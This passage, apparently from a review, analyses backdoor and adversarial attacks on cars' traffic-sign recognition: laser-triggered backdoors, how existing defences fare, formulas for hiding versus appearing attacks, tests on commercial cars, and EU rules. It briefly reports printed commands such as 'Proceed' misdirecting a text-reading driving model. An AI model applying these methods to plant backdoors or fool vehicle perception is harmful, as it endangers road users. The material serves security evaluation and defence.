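Zimmer and colleagues also tested existing defences on simulated infrared patterns in near darkness, where the attack succeeded 95.2% of the time without any defence. A median filter, which blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, reduced this to 61.8%, and a version that uses a larger region reduced it to 67.7%. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data, reduced it to 62.9%. A median filter can erase small details, but it would leave the middle of a laser spot unchanged if the spot was much wider than the filter's region.

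They gave two reasons for ruling out PatchCleanser, which covers different parts of an image in turn and checks whether the label changes. The cover must be larger than the attacker's pattern, and the infrared patterns extend over the whole sign. Covering a digit on a speed-limit sign can also make the limit impossible to read, even when nobody has attacked the sign. A laser spot is small enough to cover, so the method suits it better, but the second objection still applies.

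Laser light reflected from a rough surface interferes with itself and produces speckle, a fine grain of bright and dark points. Sato and colleagues used speckle to detect their infrared laser attack. Zimmer and colleagues point out that this would not work on their own attack, because it uses an ordinary infrared lamp, which does not produce strong speckle. The laser pointers used for LaserMark should produce it, and it would help to distinguish a laser spot from a red border or a reflected brake light. It is unclear whether a car's camera could record such fine grain from 20 or 30 metres away, though the phone photographs might partly answer this.

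### What an independent test would need

For the laser and ink backdoors, the researchers who designed the attacks also ran all the defence tests described here. The results may still be right, but an attack looks stronger when defences fail, so its designers have little reason to spend weeks improving a defence. The detectors for adversarial light have the opposite problem, because their designers built them around attacks they already knew.

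An independent team could start with the laser attack, whose code and photographs are public. It should first plant an ordinary sticker backdoor in the same sign data and run the same defences on it, a comparison Xu and colleagues do not report. If Activation Clustering also missed 90% of the sticker images, the cause would lie in the dataset, the number of copies or the software, and the result would be weak evidence about lasers.

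Testing defences that inspect finished networks requires many networks, both clean and backdoored. A single backdoored network can show that Neural Cleanse missed one case, but not how often it would miss others or wrongly flag a clean network. Popovic and colleagues used thousands of networks for this reason. Training even twenty of each kind on the sign data, with different target labels and random initialisations, would be a considerable improvement.

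The team would need photographs of signs under ordinary coloured light to measure how often defences at the camera raise false alarms. They should also choose every threshold on one set of signs and report the results on another.

Abbasi and colleagues argue that researchers should test defences against attackers who know about them and adapt. For example, an attacker who expected a search for near-identical pictures could replace the original images instead of copying them, and one who expected *Laser Guard* could train the backdoor on fainter spots. Either change might make the backdoor less reliable, so the test should measure how much attack success the attacker loses by avoiding detection.

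## From a misread image to a vehicle's behaviour

Xu and colleagues evaluated their attack on individual photographs. On the road, a camera records the same sign dozens of times as the car approaches, and other software combines the readings before the car responds. One wrong label can therefore lead to a dangerous manoeuvre, a wrong symbol on the dashboard, or no effect at all.

### From a label to the brakes

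A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the last 50 metres before a sign in 3.6 seconds. A camera that records 20 frames per second takes 72 pictures in that time. If the detector loses the sign, the tracker typically keeps it on record for three seconds at most.

This already makes it harder to hide an object. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) considers a tracker that keeps a lost object for 60 frames, or two seconds at 30 frames per second. An attack that only makes the detector miss the object must succeed in at least 60 consecutive frames to guarantee that the tracker drops it. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time.

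The planner may also have information from other sources. A map could contradict a false speed limit, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that 12 of the 13 brands they identified as having sign recognition use maps this way. The websites and manuals of those brands mention only the camera. For a missed stop sign, the sensors that detect other vehicles matter more. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, points out that a self-driving car will still sense cross traffic and brake. This helps only if the sensors detect the other vehicle in time.

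The effect of a misread sign depends on the car. Many systems only display the sign, so a false reading does harm only if the driver believes it. Others warn a driver who exceeds the displayed limit, or slow the car down. If the car acts on signs itself, a supervising driver has to notice the error and intervene.

### A simulated car that stopped anyway

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether stickers that hide a stop sign from a detector also make a car drive past the stop line. They filmed printed stop signs from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often four detectors found the sign at each distance. They then fed these detection rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner from the Baidu Apollo driving system and standard controllers for speed and steering.

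The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames, yet the simulated car stopped properly in every run, at 25, 30 and 35 mph, under all five combinations of attack and detector. The attacks worked mainly at distances that did not matter for stopping. A car needs about 15 metres to brake from 30 mph, and one of the attacked detectors still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The tracker had therefore recorded the sign before the car had to start braking.

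The team then designed attacks that accounted for the car's braking distance and the rest of the driving system, which raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points. The first result therefore shows that a high image-level score does not reliably predict what the car will do, not that such attacks are harmless. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the same result as a reason to test attacks on real hardware with the whole driving system running.

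### Published attacks on four commercial cars

Wang's group next tested four consumer cars from model years 2023 and 2024, which they borrowed or rented for the same study that surveyed the fifteen brands. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

They reproduced RP2, SIB and FTE, three published attacks that hide signs. They computed each attack on two public detectors, which gave six versions for each type of sign. They put the signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and drove each car past at 5 mph, three times per version. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before it passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed-limit sign.

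| Car | Sign | Versions that hid the sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models. The two versions that worked succeeded on all three runs, so at least one popular car had a serious weakness.

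With only three runs per version, an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail every run about one time in twenty. The low speed may also have made the attacks look weaker than they are. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, and the software needs to recognise the sign only briefly in that time. At 35 mph, the car covers the same distance in about three seconds.

These rates are not estimates for a laser backdoor, because the stickers had to work against a network the team was unfamiliar with. But the team's findings about how the cars store signs apply to any attack that changes a sign's label.

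### Signs that stay in memory

To find out why so few attacks worked, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars responded in every run as if the sign were still there, and Car 1 never did.

The team calls this spatial memorization. Once the software detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car passes that location, however long that takes. A tracker's memory, by contrast, runs out after a few seconds.

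The design makes sense for drivers. A new speed limit applies only once the car reaches the sign, and the three cars that recognise speed limits displayed the new limit when they were halfway past the sign. A stop sign should stay on the display even if a lorry briefly blocks the camera's view.

With the same design, an attacker who wants to hide a sign fails if the attack lapses even once, while one who wants to make a false sign appear may need to succeed only once.

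### Why hiding a sign is harder than making one appear

Wang and colleagues turned this into two formulas. Suppose the software can normally detect the sign from a distance d, and needs to see it for a time t to store it. A car moving at speed v then gives the software this many chances to store the sign:

m = d / (v × t)

Researchers usually measure an attack in n equal stretches of road. If f₁ is the share of frames in which the attack works in the first stretch, f₂ the share in the second, and so on, the estimated success rates for the whole system are:

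SysHA = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(m/n)

SysHA is for hiding attacks, which have to succeed at every chance, so its formula multiplies the success rates. SysAA is for appearing attacks, which need to succeed only once. Its formula multiplies the failure rates to get the probability that the attack never works, then subtracts this from 1. With equal image-level rates, SysAA is never lower than SysHA, because an attack that succeeds at every chance has also succeeded at least once.

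The RP2 attack illustrates the hiding formula. Against a detector that the attacker knew fully, it hid the sign in 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% of frames in six 5-metre stretches, starting nearest the sign, for an average of 56.8%. At 30 mph, with t at one second, m is 2.2 and SysHA is 15%. With t at half a second, SysHA falls to 2%. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows t exactly, although one second was enough in the parked-car tests, so Wang and colleagues averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds.

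| Attack | Frames in which it hid the sign | Estimated success against the whole system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The formulas can also change which attack looks more successful. The SIB paper proposed a hiding attack and an appearing attack. The hiding attack fooled about three times as large a share of frames, but the appearing attack did better in the system-level estimates, at 87.6% against 45.1%.

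The image-level score can overstate or understate the system-level rate by about 50 points. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attack fails in every frame over one half of the approach and works in every frame over the other half. Its image-level score is 50%, but it never hides a sign and always makes one appear. If an attack instead works in half the frames throughout and the software has five chances to detect a sign, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and appearing 96.9%. For hiding, the gap is widest when the attack works in about 67% of frames, because the system-level rate is then only 13.5%, or 53 points lower.

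### An attack that works in nine frames out of ten

The formulas assume that whether the attack works in one frame is independent of whether it works in the others, which is not true of real video. Suppose an attack works in 90% of frames, the car captures 40 frames of the sign in two seconds, and one clear frame is enough for the car to store the sign. The table shows how the result depends on whether the attack tends to work or fail in several frames together.

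| Relation between frames | Sign stays hidden throughout | False sign appears at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 40 independent | 1.5% | Over 99.9% |
| Five groups of eight, with the same result within each group | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| Same result in all 40 | 90% | 90% |

Pictures taken a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the top row understates the attacker's chances. The 2023 simulation by Wang and colleagues has the same weakness because it dropped each detection at random. Two attacks with the same average success rate could have quite different results if one failed in scattered frames and the other failed on whole approaches to a sign.

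Correlation can also hurt the attacker. If an attack fails in the same four frames out of 40 on every approach, perhaps because the sign is too far away for the trigger to show, it works in 90% of frames but never hides the sign for a whole approach. Xu and colleagues do not break down LaserMark's published success rates by distance, so readers cannot use them to tell these cases apart.

### Fake signs on two commercial cars

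*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later study with some of the same researchers, tested appearing attacks on commercial cars. The researchers used an image generator to make pictures that look like adverts or street art but that detectors label as traffic signs. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought the pictures showed a real sign.

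The team drove two cars from leading brands past the pictures, ten times in each arrangement. The target sign was a 5 km/h speed limit for one car and "children crossing" for the other. The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs. Between runs, the team moved the car away from the site so that a sign the car had stored on one run could not count as a success on the next.

This contrasts sharply with the 6.67% for hiding attacks and fits the explanation based on sign memory. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, because the cars and signs were different and the newer attack was much better at fooling unfamiliar networks.

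In a driving simulator, the same method made a car stop for a nonexistent stop sign in all ten runs, while three versions of earlier attacks never did. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to range. Their picture fooled a detector from as far as 30 metres away. One of the earlier attacks worked only from about 15 metres, which left the simulated car too little time to respond. An appearing attack may need to succeed only once, but a fake stop sign has to be detected while the car still has time to respond.

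### What sign memory means for a laser spot

No published study has tested a laser backdoor on a vehicle, so its effect on one has to be inferred from these results. A laser spot that changes a sign's label is both a hiding and an appearing attack, since the true sign must disappear and a false one must take its place. Wang and colleagues expect the outcome of such attacks to depend on whether a later reading overrides a stored one, but they leave the question to future work.

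An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the software reads a sign five times. It always reads the sign correctly when the spot is off, and when the spot is on, each reading independently has a 90% chance of giving the attacker's label. The table gives the attacker's success rate when the spot is on the sign for all five readings and when it is there for only the last two.

| How the software treats conflicting readings | Spot present throughout | Spot present for the last two |
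| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the first reading | 90% | 0% |
| Takes the majority | 99% | 0% |
| Keeps the last reading | 90% | 90% |
| Obeys the true sign if it was read even once | 59% | 0% |
| Obeys the false sign if it was read even once | Over 99.9% | 99% |

This weakens one of the advantages that Xu and colleagues claim for lasers, that an attacker can switch the laser on right before the camera captures the sign, leaving little time for anyone to notice it. A car's camera films continuously, and if the software has already stored the correct sign, a late spot may change nothing.

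A laser spot that appears only when the car is close to the sign could still work on a speed limit sign if the car uses its last reading, since the cars in the tests did not display a limit until they were passing the sign. A false stop sign reading that late would have the braking problem seen in the simulator.

The attacker would probably have to keep the spot on the sign from the moment the car can first read it to be confident of replacing the true sign. If that moment comes 50 metres away and the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the spot has to stay on for 3.6 seconds, which is still far less time than the days a sticker stays up. But LaserMark covers only the last 30 metres, so nobody has shown that the backdoor works over the first 20 metres of such an approach.

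Sign memory affects defences in the same way. Wang and colleagues note that a defence needs to work at only one detection opportunity to stop a sign from being hidden, but must work at all of them to keep out a false sign. A runtime detector that catches only some of the lit images may therefore protect a stop sign better than its score suggests, but do little against false stops.

### How harm depends on the direction of the error

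The attacker's choice of target label largely determines what kind of accident the backdoor could cause.

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues chose "stop and yield", so the likely result is a false stop. A car that only displays signs would show a stop sign where there is none, and most drivers would ignore it. A car that acts on signs might brake in moving traffic, where the main danger is being hit from behind. Ma and colleagues describe the same danger for a car that detects a 5 km/h limit on a motorway. How hard the car would brake, and whether the planner would act on a stop sign far from any junction, depends on software that none of these studies examined.

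A missed stop sign is potentially the worst error, because the car may enter a junction without giving way. Xu and colleagues give the example of a backdoor attack that makes a car misread a stop sign as a speed limit, which could lead to a collision, but their main experiments produce the opposite error. Missing a stop sign is also probably the hardest error to cause, because one correct reading could keep the sign in the car's memory, and a car that misses the sign may still brake for traffic it detects. A driver who relies on the display without watching the road has no such backup.

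A **wrong speed limit** that is too high can lead an automated car or an inattentive driver to speed past a school. Braking from 50 km/h takes nearly three times the distance it takes from 30 km/h. If the false limit is too low, it mostly causes annoyance, or sudden slowing if the difference is large. This error lasts longer than the others because a speed limit applies until the next sign, whereas a false stop ends once the car moves off. A spot that appears late in the car's approach also seems most likely to work for this error, since the software may display the limit only as the car passes the sign.

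### Rules for cars sold in Europe

Among European Union rules, those on speed-limit recognition come closest to this problem. All new cars sold there since July 2024 must have intelligent speed assistance, which helps drivers keep to the limit. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements and test procedures. According to the annex submitted to the Council of the European Union, the system must display the speed limit and either warn the driver or control the speed. It may get the limit from road signs, signals sent by roadside infrastructure, electronic maps, or a combination of these.

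The European Commission describes the system as an aid that leaves the driver in full control of the car's speed at all times. A false limit should therefore cause a wrong warning or an unwanted slowdown that the driver can override. Driver control offers less protection when the false limit is too high, because the system then gives no warning and the driver has to notice that one is missing.

The rules also limit how well maps can guard against misread signs. A recital in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021) states that the actual presence of a numerical speed-limit sign should always take precedence over other information in the vehicle. This makes sense at roadworks, where a temporary sign is right and the map is out of date, but a system that applied the principle strictly would also use a misread sign over a correct map. A manufacturer could perhaps reduce the risk by treating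 implausible changes, such as 5 km/h on a motorway, as probable misreadings.

UN Regulation 155, which the EU applies to new vehicles, covers cybersecurity more generally. It requires manufacturers to have a management system for identifying and handling cyber risks, including those from suppliers, during development, production and use. Its list of threats includes hardware or software engineered to enable an attack. A backdoored network seems to fit that description, but the regulation does not specify how to check training data or test a network for hidden triggers.

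Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components, but Article 2 exempts systems covered by EU vehicle-approval law from most of the act's direct requirements. The Commission has to take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. A carmaker's duty to guard against poisoned sign images therefore currently comes mainly from the general wording of Regulation 155.

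### Attacks outside the laboratory

As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed backdoor attack on a vehicle on the road, with a laser or any other trigger. Recent news about fooling self-driving software still comes from researchers. In February 2026, for example, Ismail reported on a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz that used printed commands such as "Proceed" to misdirect a driving model that can read text. The team worked in simulation and with a miniature robotic car, and Ismail does not consider the method a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet.

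The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no attacks have happened. Sign recognition also makes mistakes without interference, so an investigator would probably need the camera images from the approach to see whether there was a spot, and the network to test whether the spot caused the error.
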